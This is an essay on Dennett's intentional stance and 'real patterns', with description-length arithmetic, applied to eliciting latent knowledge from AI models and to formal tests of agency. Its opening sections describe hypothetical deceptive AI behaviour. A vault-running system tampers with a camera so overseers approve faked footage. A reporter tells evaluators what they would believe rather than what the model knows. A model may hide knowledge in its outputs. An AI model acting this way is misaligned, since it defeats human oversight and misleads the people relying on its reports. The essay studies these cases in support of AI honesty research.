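# The intentional stance and real patterns as a test of what a model knows

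## What it means to ask whether a model knows something

The intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and working out what an agent with its beliefs and desires would do. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) argued that a belief assigned to a system is a "real pattern" when assigning it describes the system's behaviour far more briefly than an item-by-item record could. This theory bears on a practical problem in AI safety. A trained model may hold information about the world that its developers lack and want. Getting the model to report that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and nobody can tell whether a method works without some idea of what the model knew.

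Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the building using many sensors and actuators, and it can operate the actuators in combinations too complicated for a person to follow. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model trained on camera images that predicts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor, people (or a model trained to imitate their ratings) judge the predicted footage, and the vault carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

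This works as long as the footage shows what is actually in the room. But one of the sequences may tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond on its pedestal after a thief has taken it, and the judges would approve that footage. The predictor could hardly have predicted the footage correctly without taking the tampering into account, because the camera's output now depends on the tampering and not on the room, so it is natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. More cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough planner might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they would rather ask the model.

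Asking the predictor what it knows requires a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenes that people understand completely, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. People label these scenes and train the reporter to match the labels, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can label.

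To see how the hope might fail, suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different net. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The reporter we want, the *direct translator*, uses the predictor's variables to work out the value of the human variable and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to compute what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

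The two reporters give identical answers on the training scenes, where people are always right, so they have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). They differ on the doctored footage, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The problem is worse if the people who label the scenes make systematic mistakes, because training then rewards the human simulator for reproducing them.

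Five years later, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated the problem in terms of causal diagrams and proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The proof assumes that the evaluator would make a mistake somewhere outside the training scenes, as in the vault, and that the training strategy has no preference among equally capable agents. It therefore does not rule out strategies that look inside the model or favour one sort of reporter over another. But any such strategy needs some fact about what the predictor believes for the reporter to match. Friedl and colleagues stipulate that their agent has beliefs, in the form of a causal model over the same variables that its developers use. They do not address whether a real network has such beliefs, or which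 ones.

### The informal criteria

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. They instead list features that, if all present, make it hard to deny that a model knew better than the answer it gave. The question must have a clear meaning and be about something real outside the model, such as the diamond. The better answer must be very different from the one the model gave. People must roughly understand the observable effects of the thing in question, and the model must understand how people talk about it.

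The remaining conditions concern training and the model's computation. The fact must affect the training loss, so that different outputs would have been best if the fact had been different. Some feature of the model's computation must robustly track the fact, and this tracking must cause the model's lower loss. The same must hold for the particular scene in question. The model's output must do better in the real world than it would in a world where the other answer was right, and it must do so because of that same feature.

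The causal clause rules out features that merely correlate with tampering. Suppose tampering happens only at night in the training footage, and the predictor has an internal feature for darkness, which it uses to draw shadows. The feature correlates with tampering, but it lowers the loss only by getting the shadows right, so it would be odd to credit the predictor with knowledge of tampering on that basis. The case for knowledge is strong if a feature responds to action sequences that corrupt the camera, and the predictor draws the right picture because of that feature.

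Christiano and colleagues do not offer these features as a definition of knowledge. They do not claim that the features are necessary, they allow that a model might have all of them and intuitively still not know, and they leave the final verdict to human judgement. They argue that a sharper definition can wait because every training method proposed so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. This seems to me a reasonable way to organise research, but only until some reporter answers well in all the clear cases. Its developers will then have to decide what it should say in the unclear ones, and intuitions about the inside of a large neural network will give them little guidance.

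The list also combines two things that a theory of belief might separate. One is success at prediction, which an observer can measure from outside, and the other is an internal feature with a particular causal role, which an observer can find only by examining the model's internals. Dennett's test requires only success at prediction.

### Belief and knowledge

Dennett's theory is about belief, while people who work on AI mostly speak of knowledge. On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, such as a confident but groundless belief that a coin will land tails when it then does. But it does not exclude all luck. In an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara,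 travellers on a hot day think they see water. They are looking at a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had reason for it, but few would call it knowledge. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the analysis, but none is widely accepted.

Little of this matters in the vault example. Some philosophers recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts those who answer "Vienna" without asking for their reasons. Someone who asks whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone is using "know" in much the same way.

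When the aim is honesty, we can also drop the requirement that what a model knows be true. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest without being truthful. A direct translator is likewise meant to pass on the predictor's errors along with everything else. For this purpose, the hard part of deciding whether a model knows something is deciding whether it believes it.

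AI researchers have not been careful about the difference. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found that their field uses the word "somewhat haphazardly". Researchers commonly credit a language model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", although the same model may answer Hamburg when the wording changes. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two groups preferred different definitions. One of the five, taken from J. L. Austin, ties knowledge to successful prediction. It is easy to confuse with Dennett's view, but Austin means the knower's predictions about the world, while Dennett means an observer's predictions about the believer.

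According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a model's internal states may contain information that people can extract without those states being knowledge. Tree rings, for example, record dry summers, but no one thinks the tree has beliefs about the weather. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires. Representationalists say a belief requires an internal state that stands for its content. Interpretationists start from an interpretation, which assigns particular beliefs and desires to a system. They say that to have a belief is to be well predicted or explained by an interpretation that includes it.

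The interpretationist's condition can at least be measured. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used a model's answers to some of the requests to infer its degree of belief about each case, expressed as a single number, and then predicted the remaining answers from that number. The predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and did much worse for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for capable models, but leave aside whether interpretationism is the right account of belief.

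A single real number can encode any behaviour if there is no limit on how it is decoded. Their method therefore allowed only very simple rules for getting from the number to an answer, such as a probability of acting that rises steadily with the degree of belief. Without some such limit, the "belief" would fit any behaviour, because the rule would contain all the information.

### Description length

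Information theory has a standard way to account for the information contained in a rule. The *description length* of some data is the number of bits needed to state them in a fixed code. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats "0001". Listing the digits takes 10,000 bits, and Dennett calls this kind of listing a bit map. A one-line program that prints "0001" 2,500 times produces the same string and takes about 350 bits, at eight bits per character.

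Now flip ten of the digits at random. The program is wrong in ten places, and a list of those places puts it right. Fourteen bits are enough to pick out any one position among 10,000, so the list costs 140 bits, and the program and its corrections come to about 490. This is a *two-part code*. If H is the hypothesis (here the program) and D the data, the total length is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(D|H) is the length of the data when encoded with the help of H. Writing the ten exceptions into the program would empty the second part and lengthen the first by about as much, so only the total counts. A string of fair coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

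When a hypothesis about behaviour gives probabilities, as it usually does, the second part has a natural measure. An outcome to which the hypothesis gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 50%, about 0.015 bits for 99% and 6.6 bits for 1%. A confident prediction therefore adds very few bits if it is right and many if it is wrong.

The first part is harder to measure because a hypothesis's length depends on the code chosen for hypotheses. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. For any data, the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, however long the data. This bound helps with long strings but is of little use for short ones. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a neural network's parameters must also be rounded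 to some precision before they can be stated, and the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts.

Applied to a model, Dennett's proposal compares two descriptions of the model's outputs over many situations. One is the bit map, which records every output exactly, and the other is an interpretation of the model together with a list of the interpretation's errors. If the interpretation and error list are much shorter than the bit map, then on Dennett's view the beliefs that the interpretation attributes to the model are real. The main question is whether this saving justifies attributing those beliefs. It might not if, for instance, another interpretation saved as many bits but assigned different beliefs.

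Alignment researchers already use description length to judge explanations of how a model arrives at its predictions, and Christiano and colleagues consider choosing a reporter by how much it helps to compress the predictor. How this use relates to Dennett's is a further question, because an account of a model's computation compresses different data from an account of its behaviour.

A model may also have knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. A network may carry information that it doesn't use to produce its outputs, and mentioning that information doesn't make a description of the outputs any shorter. Or a model may shape its outputs to hide something it knows, in which case the shortest description of its behaviour may be that it doesn't know it. The vault example contains a small version of this problem, because a system fitted with the human simulator believes that the diamond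 is safe if we judge it by its answers alone.

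## Dennett's test of when a belief is a real pattern

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with the example of trying to beat a computer at chess. A player can predict the computer's next move in three ways. From the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of nature to the state of the hardware, which would mean following the electricity through the circuits. From the *design stance*, the player relies on what the computer was built to do, working through the program and assuming that the hardware will carry it out. From the *intentional stance*, the player ignores both hardware and program and asks which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has about the game.

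A design-stance prediction assumes that nothing is broken, so it can't tell us what an alarm clock will do after somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium, an example from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). An intentional-stance prediction also assumes that the design is good, so it fails if a chess program misses strong moves. Dennett thought this risk was worth taking because the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

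### How the intentional stance assigns beliefs

An observer who treats something as a rational agent still has to decide which beliefs and desires to attribute to it. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute those the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.

The main rule for beliefs is that an observer attributes to an agent every true belief that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could easily learn what proportion of people there wear glasses, but usually has no reason to, so the observer does not attribute that belief. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe something because he rightly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever and did not mean to deceive him. For desires, the observer starts with a short list,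 including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the agent believes to be a means to these. The observer first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downwards when the agent falls short.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and a piece of cheese at the one on the right. We attribute to the mouse the belief that the cat and the cheese are there, along with desires to eat and to avoid danger, and predict that it will go right. We also assume that it can draw the conclusion, because we couldn't predict the behavior of a creature that never acted on what followed from its beliefs.

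This procedure is circular. If the mouse walked up to the cat, we could conclude either that it had not seen the cat or that it did not mind being eaten, and we could not tell which from that one movement. Dennett accepts the circularity, but on his account the choice is limited by the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. When a prediction fails, people usually revise their view of what the agent knew or how much it cared about each goal, and doubt its rationality only as a last resort.

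Having information in the sense that explains behavior takes more than storing it. Dennett's example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He possesses its information in some sense, but a chess computer must possess information about the board in a stronger sense for that information to explain its moves.

The intentional stance can be applied to almost anything, which risks making it uninformative. In *True Believers*, Dennett applies it to the lectern in front of him, supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. An interpretation has to supply predictions that we could not easily have made without it. To count as a believer, a system must be reliably predictable in this way, and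 its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

A thermostat barely meets this standard. We might say it believes the room is too cold, but the same device connected to a float and a valve would regulate the water in a tank, so there is little reason to say its belief is about temperature. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised, and it becomes more reasonable to say its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. Dennett's test looks only at behaviour, but he argues that passing it in a rich and varied environment places heavy demands on a system's internal organisation.

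### The Martian who needs only physics

If belief depends on successful prediction, it might seem to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett with a thought experiment. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. To them we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers, and they would never need to mention our beliefs. Would we then be believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers?

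Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialing to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that the broker could have used many other movements, or that somebody else could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her side of the conversation reveals that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will pull up within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every event on the route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from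 the house. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the human had almost none of the information the Martian used.

*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which tiny nickel spheres, floating on water in an alternating magnetic field, assembled themselves into "snakes". A snake that had picked up a plastic bead swam about and collected loose spheres, growing and speeding up as it did so. Like Dennett's Martian, physicists can explain all of this with physics alone, using Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations and the equations of fluid flow. Yet people who watch the snakes find it hard not to call them hungry. beim Graben takes the intentional stance to provide only a necessary condition for real belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the stronger claim that anything the stance predicts well is a believer. But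 the urge to call a snake hungry is not evidence that doing so helps predict its behavior. The snakes move erratically, and an observer who attributes hunger to one may be no better at predicting where it will go next.

One could reply on the Martian's behalf that a perfect physicist could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with another finger, and could repeat this for as many variations as he liked. He would then have a vast list of cases with the same outcome, but he would still lack a short statement of what they share. *True Believers* calls what the cases share a pattern without defining the word, and Dennett defined it ten years later.

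### The bar-code frames

Dennett begins *Real Patterns* with six frames of dots, all printed by one program. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. Along each row the program alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which gives five black squares in a line, a pattern Dennett calls *bar code*. The program also added random noise, which gave some dots the wrong colour: 1% in frame D, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F. At 50% each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so no trace of the squares remains.

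A bit map of any frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if the smallest program that specifies it has about as many bits as the series. A series therefore has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the bit map. Frame D has a pattern because Dennett can describe it as bar code with a short list of exceptions. Noisier frames need longer lists.

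Dennett does not work out how long the lists of exceptions would be. Picking out one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. Listing the nine exceptions in frame D therefore takes about 88 bits, far fewer than the 900 in the bit map. Listing the 90 exceptions in frame B takes 883 bits, which leaves only 17 bits to describe the bar code itself if the total is to be shorter than the bit map. Frames A and C each have about 225 exceptions, and listing them takes 2,208 bits, more than twice the length of the bit map. By this method only frame D clearly has the pattern, although Dennett says that we can see it in all the frames from A to E.

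A better code exists. We can treat "bar code with 25% noise" as a hypothesis that gives each dot a 75% chance of having the expected colour. A dot that has it then adds −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.415 bits, and an exception adds 2 bits. The total for frame A is

675 × 0.415 + 225 × 2 ≈ 730 bits,

which is 170 bits less than the bit map. The list of positions was so long because it spent 9.8 bits on every exception, however common exceptions were. The same calculation for the other frames gives the figures below, which leave out the cost of stating the bar code and the noise rate.

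| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits to list their positions | Bits in the ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,915 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

Dennett says that the description of frame F will on average be only trivially longer than its bit map. This is true of the ideal code, but a list of exceptions would be almost five times as long as the bit map.

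The length of the bar code's description matters too. Dennett's wording, "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white, etc.", has 57 characters, or 456 bits at eight bits each. Adding this to the 730 bits for frame A makes the description longer than the bit map, and frame B passes by only about 20 bits. In a graphics language with a short command for stripes, the bar code might take 40 bits, and both frames would pass easily. *Randomness* (2001) calls the length of the shortest description an intrinsic property of an object, but for a string as short as frame A, the choice of language can easily change that length by more than the 170 bits saved before the bar code is counted.

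Dennett counts a frame as having a pattern only if a general system, one that can describe every possible frame of 900 dots, can describe it in fewer bits than the bit map. If any code were allowed, someone could name the frames "A" to "F" and transmit a single letter. A general system has to name 2⁹⁰⁰ frames, so its longest names would take as many bits as the bit map. This requirement is not quite enough, because a general code can still be designed around one frame. Suppose "0" means frame F and "1" means that a bit map follows. This code can describe every frame, using one bit for frame F and 901 for any other, so frame F would have a real pattern by Dennett's definition. That result depends on choosing the code after seeing the frame, so the test needs a code fixed beforehand.

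### Patterns that nobody has found

Dennett says that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If we translated frame B into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, the result would look random to us, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The pattern would still be there, and creatures with other senses or interests might notice it at once. A pattern's existence therefore doesn't depend on any particular observer, which allows Dennett to say that human beliefs would be real even if the Martians never noticed them.

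The clause implies that frame F may have a real pattern, a consequence Dennett does not discuss. He mentions in a footnote that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short routine, and that anyone with the routine can reproduce them exactly. The noise in his frames came from such a routine. If the routine and its starting value fit into fewer than 900 bits, frame F has a real pattern, though it is not the bar code and no viewer could see it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction in terms.

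Producing a short description shows that a pattern exists, but failing to find such a description proves little. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) notes that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string, so in practice people have to compare the descriptions they have thought of.

### Noise and the betting test

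Chaitin's definition requires exact reproduction and makes no allowance for noise or error, which *Computational Mechanics* (1999) counts among the difficulties of applying it to natural processes. Dennett allows for noise, depending on what we want the description for. If we want to reproduce every dot, the description must include the exceptions. At other times it is enough to say that a frame is bar code with 25% noise. Frames A and C, and about 2⁷²⁵ others, then have the same pattern, although their wrong dots are in different places. We may also want to remove the noise, as a copy editor corrects spelling mistakes.

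If a description may contain errors, we need a way to tell a noisy pattern from no pattern. Dennett uses betting as the test, and imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code and expects it to be wrong as often as it is in frame E. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both will do better than chance, so Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

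Jones can make more money than Brown by betting on a less accurate pattern, though Brown might object that his own pattern is more real because it leads to fewer mistakes. If each stakes a dollar at even odds on every bet, Jones wins 67% of his bets and makes an average of 34 cents per bet, while Brown wins 95% and makes 90 cents. But Brown's predictions take longer to work out. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown places one, Jones makes $1.02 for every 90 cents Brown makes. Which pattern is better to use depends on how much work the calculations take and how much harm the mistakes do. Dennett thinks that evolution and culture have mostly settled such trade-offs for us. Scientists also make them, for example when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

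Betting and compression are more closely connected than Dennett makes explicit. A hypothesis that gives the right probabilities and beats chance also saves bits, as the ideal code did for frame A. The saving is objective once the data and the code are fixed, but how much error to accept and how much effort to spend avoiding it depend on the user. Gładziejewski makes the same distinction in Dennett's theory, between facts about compression, which do not depend on the observer, and the choice among patterns, which partly does.

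### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett moves from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game has a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell turns on or stays on. With any other number, it turns off or stays off. This rule is the entire physics of the Game of Life world, so anyone who applies it to every cell can predict the future perfectly, as the Martian can.

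Some configurations hold together, such as the *glider*, a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears a little further along the diagonal every four ticks. An *eater* can destroy a glider that runs into it and then recover its own form. A person who knows these objects can take the design stance and predict roughly what a large configuration will do without applying the rule to each cell, although the prediction may fail if stray debris gets in the way. The design stance introduces new objects, because in the physical description nothing moves and cells only turn on and off. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, finds a similar puzzle in physics, where theories describe the same matter as particles at one scale and as a continuous fluid at another. He thinks real patterns are only part of the solution.

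Mathematicians have proved that gliders, eaters and similar parts could in principle make up a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing configuration containing such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would fill a screen three kilometres across. The Turing machine could be programmed to play chess against itself.

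Someone who looked at this screen without knowing what it was would probably see only a haze of dots. Predicting the next move by physics would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes about 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. Someone who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could instead look at the position on the board, work out White's best move and predict the corresponding stream. The rule and the starting configuration already describe the whole future compactly, so this method mainly saves calculation. The prediction could be wrong if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine.

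Most of this enormous saving comes from knowing that the configuration plays chess and how it encodes the moves. Dennett says elsewhere in the paper that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only about 90% of the legal moves in chess. If the remaining moves are equally likely, then assuming that the player wants to win, and not just that it obeys the rules, saves log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits a move, which is about 130 bits over forty moves. That is enough to win a lot of bets, but it is tiny beside the 10¹³ cells on the screen. The comparison with physics therefore makes the case for beliefs and desires look stronger than it is, because much of the saving comes from the design stance.

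The data have also changed, from the cells on the screen to the moves. The chess interpretation leaves the colour of most cells undetermined, so it would need an immense list of corrections to describe the screen exactly. It is a short description only of the moves. Anyone applying the test has to say which data the interpretation is supposed to compress.

### Five positions on the reality of beliefs

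Dennett uses patterns to locate his view among four others. The strictest is that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". For Fodor, the pattern we see in behaviour is real only if the brain contains a matching pattern with less noise. The six frames were produced in a similar way, by a program that contained a perfect bar code and added noise to it.

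Dennett answers with another set of frames, made in nearly the opposite way. He started with black dots scattered around five centres, so that the dark patches had blurred edges. A second program repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave them all the colour of the majority, which gradually produced fairly sharp edges. A careful observer could tell these frames from the originals because the edges are more often a dot out of place, but "bar code" is still an efficient description of them. Dennett suggests that, in a similar way, the underlying processes in people's brains are complicated and graded, and putting them into words makes them look like a set of definite beliefs.

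Dennett separates two empirical claims, one about a pattern in behaviour and the other about a matching pattern in the brain that produces it. Evidence against the second would not refute the first. This distinction does not show that Fodor was wrong, and in *True Believers* Dennett even expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. A representationalist will reply that only the claim about the brain is a claim about belief.

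The philosopher Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that the pattern is in behaviour, but he thought two good interpretations of a person could differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. Dennett thinks this is too optimistic, because two interpretations might be about equally successful overall and still disagree about something as serious as whether a woman will kill herself. He therefore calls his own realism milder than Davidson's.

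Richard Rorty's position is milder still. He holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which also gives its followers a detailed system of patterns. He answers that nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Paul Churchland, at the far end of the range, admired the predictive power of everyday psychology but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett grants that a description of the brain would predict some of what now looks like noise, but it might be so laborious to use that hardly anyone would want to switch to it.

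Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are points rather than physical things but which physicists have good reason to talk about. His "lost sock centre", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. He declines to say whether this makes him a realist or an instrumentalist, who regards beliefs as mere tools for prediction. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids saying how the intentional level relates to the physical one. The arithmetic of the frames gives this objection some force, because beating the bit map is a low standard. Even frame E can meet it, with fewer than 80 bits to spare, and many different patterns in the same data may meet it too.

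### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* took Dennett to be saying that beliefs have no causal powers. If a belief is only a pattern in what a person does, the person's neurons seem to cause all of the behavior. Dennett replies that this conclusion relies on too narrow a notion of causation, taken from a few examples in physics and chemistry. In his view, anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference we can test by experiment.

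Dennett's example is a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe there is free food. Changing the colour of the lettering will affect the crowd less than changing what the sign means to passers-by. To predict and explain the size of the crowd, we have to talk about what people believe.

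The example supports Dennett because it involves an intervention as well as a successful prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. With the sign, we can change the wording and watch the crowd's behaviour change. But the experiment manipulates the sign rather than the belief, so it shows that meaning affects behaviour without showing which internal state is responsible, or whether any single state is. Christiano and colleagues ask for more when they require that a particular feature of a model's computation track the fact and cause the model's success.

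## Formal versions of the intentional stance

Dennett never specified a procedure that a computer could run to tell whether something is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) provides two things such a procedure needs: a probability for everything an agent with a given goal might do, including mistakes, and an alternative description that doesn't use goals.

Orseau and colleagues describe an observer watching a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. A *device* is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, based on what has happened so far. An *agent* has a goal, expressed as a utility function that scores what happens, and an error rate, which is the fraction of steps on which it doesn't take one of the best actions for that goal. A device rule such as "turn right at a wall" doesn't describe the system's physics, so devices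 are closer to Dennett's design stance than to the physical stance, which Orseau and colleagues present as their counterpart.

The paper compares device and agent descriptions of a few familiar things. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so the device description is better. The two descriptions of a thermostat are about equally short. For AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well without searching ahead, the device description is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description is just that it wants to win.

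To compare the two kinds of description, the observer averages the predictions of all the devices, weighted by their prior probabilities, and does the same for the agents. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that these two mixtures give to the observed outputs, and the observer starts with even odds, then Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | outputs) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The description length of the outputs under a mixture is −log₂ of their probability under that mixture, so each bit by which the description is shorter under the mixture of agents doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

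### The balloon experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, which allow about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon of the four. The experimenters steered the triangle along several paths and calculated how well each mixture predicted them. The prediction losses, in bits, were as follows.

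| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 10 bits, or odds of more than 900 to 1. The roundabout path to the blue balloon also looks like an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. For the path that changes direction halfway, the agents' figure depends on whether they can switch goals for a small penalty. If they can't, the figure rises to 133 bits and the path favours a device.

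The random path shows a gap in the method. A bit map of its 100 moves takes 200 bits, fewer than either mixture needs, so by Dennett's standard neither description captures a pattern. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, because it only compares the two kinds of description and has no option for rejecting both.

Critics more often object that Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand. An observer considering every possible utility function would find many spurious ones. For any path, there is a utility function that rewards exactly that path. It predicts the path perfectly but takes about as many bits to state as the path itself, so penalizing goals with long descriptions would rule it out.

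Another spurious goal is a constant reward, which is very short to state and makes every action optimal. Some critics think it would always be the best explanation, but this confuses being consistent with behaviour and predicting it. An agent that doesn't care what happens spreads its probability evenly over the four moves, so encoding its behaviour takes 2 bits a step, far more than with any goal that predicts well. Indifference could still be the best explanation of the random path. If we add it as a fifth goal, the 100 random moves take 200 bits plus 2.3 to name the goal, which is 2 bits less than the devices need. The system would then probably be an agent with no preferences. This assumes that we don't add bits for an error rate, which an indifferent agent can't have. The formula Orseau and colleagues use for a single fixed goal would add nearly 7 bits for it, and the devices would still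 need fewer bits in total.

For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each device a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its program. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so every agent would also be a device, with a fixed number of extra bits for the planner. They therefore consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. Agents would then have too great an advantage, because their planning time is not penalized, so Orseau and colleagues propose counting each goal as, say, twice its length, though the theory doesn't determine this factor.

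The treatment of error is also crude, because it models mistakes as random departures from the best action. An average chess player who loses to a grandmaster hasn't been playing the best moves with a few random ones mixed in, and someone who has misread a map will make a long run of wrong turns that are consistent with the misreading. The general theory allows an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, but in the experiments every agent plans with the true map, and only its goal is unknown.

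### Twenty steps to the east

Suppose a system makes 20 moves on a grid, each in one of four directions. If we treat it as a device that moves at random, each move has a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits to encode. The 20 moves therefore take 40 bits, the same as a bit map.

Now suppose that the system's goal lies to the east along a corridor, and that it takes the single best move at every step. We describe it as an agent that makes a random move 10% of the time. A random move is the best one a quarter of the time, so this agent makes the best move with probability 0.925. Encoding each best move takes −log₂ 0.925, or about 0.11 bits, and encoding twenty takes 2.25 bits. Naming the goal from a list of 100 takes another log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The total is 8.9 bits, about 31 fewer than the 40 needed to encode the moves at 2 bits each.

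Describing the system as a device that always goes east, with the same error rate, also takes 2.25 bits for the moves. If the device's rule comes from a list of 100 simple rules, naming it also takes 6.6 bits, so the two descriptions are equally long. The agent description predicts the moves very well, but this is no evidence that the system has a goal.

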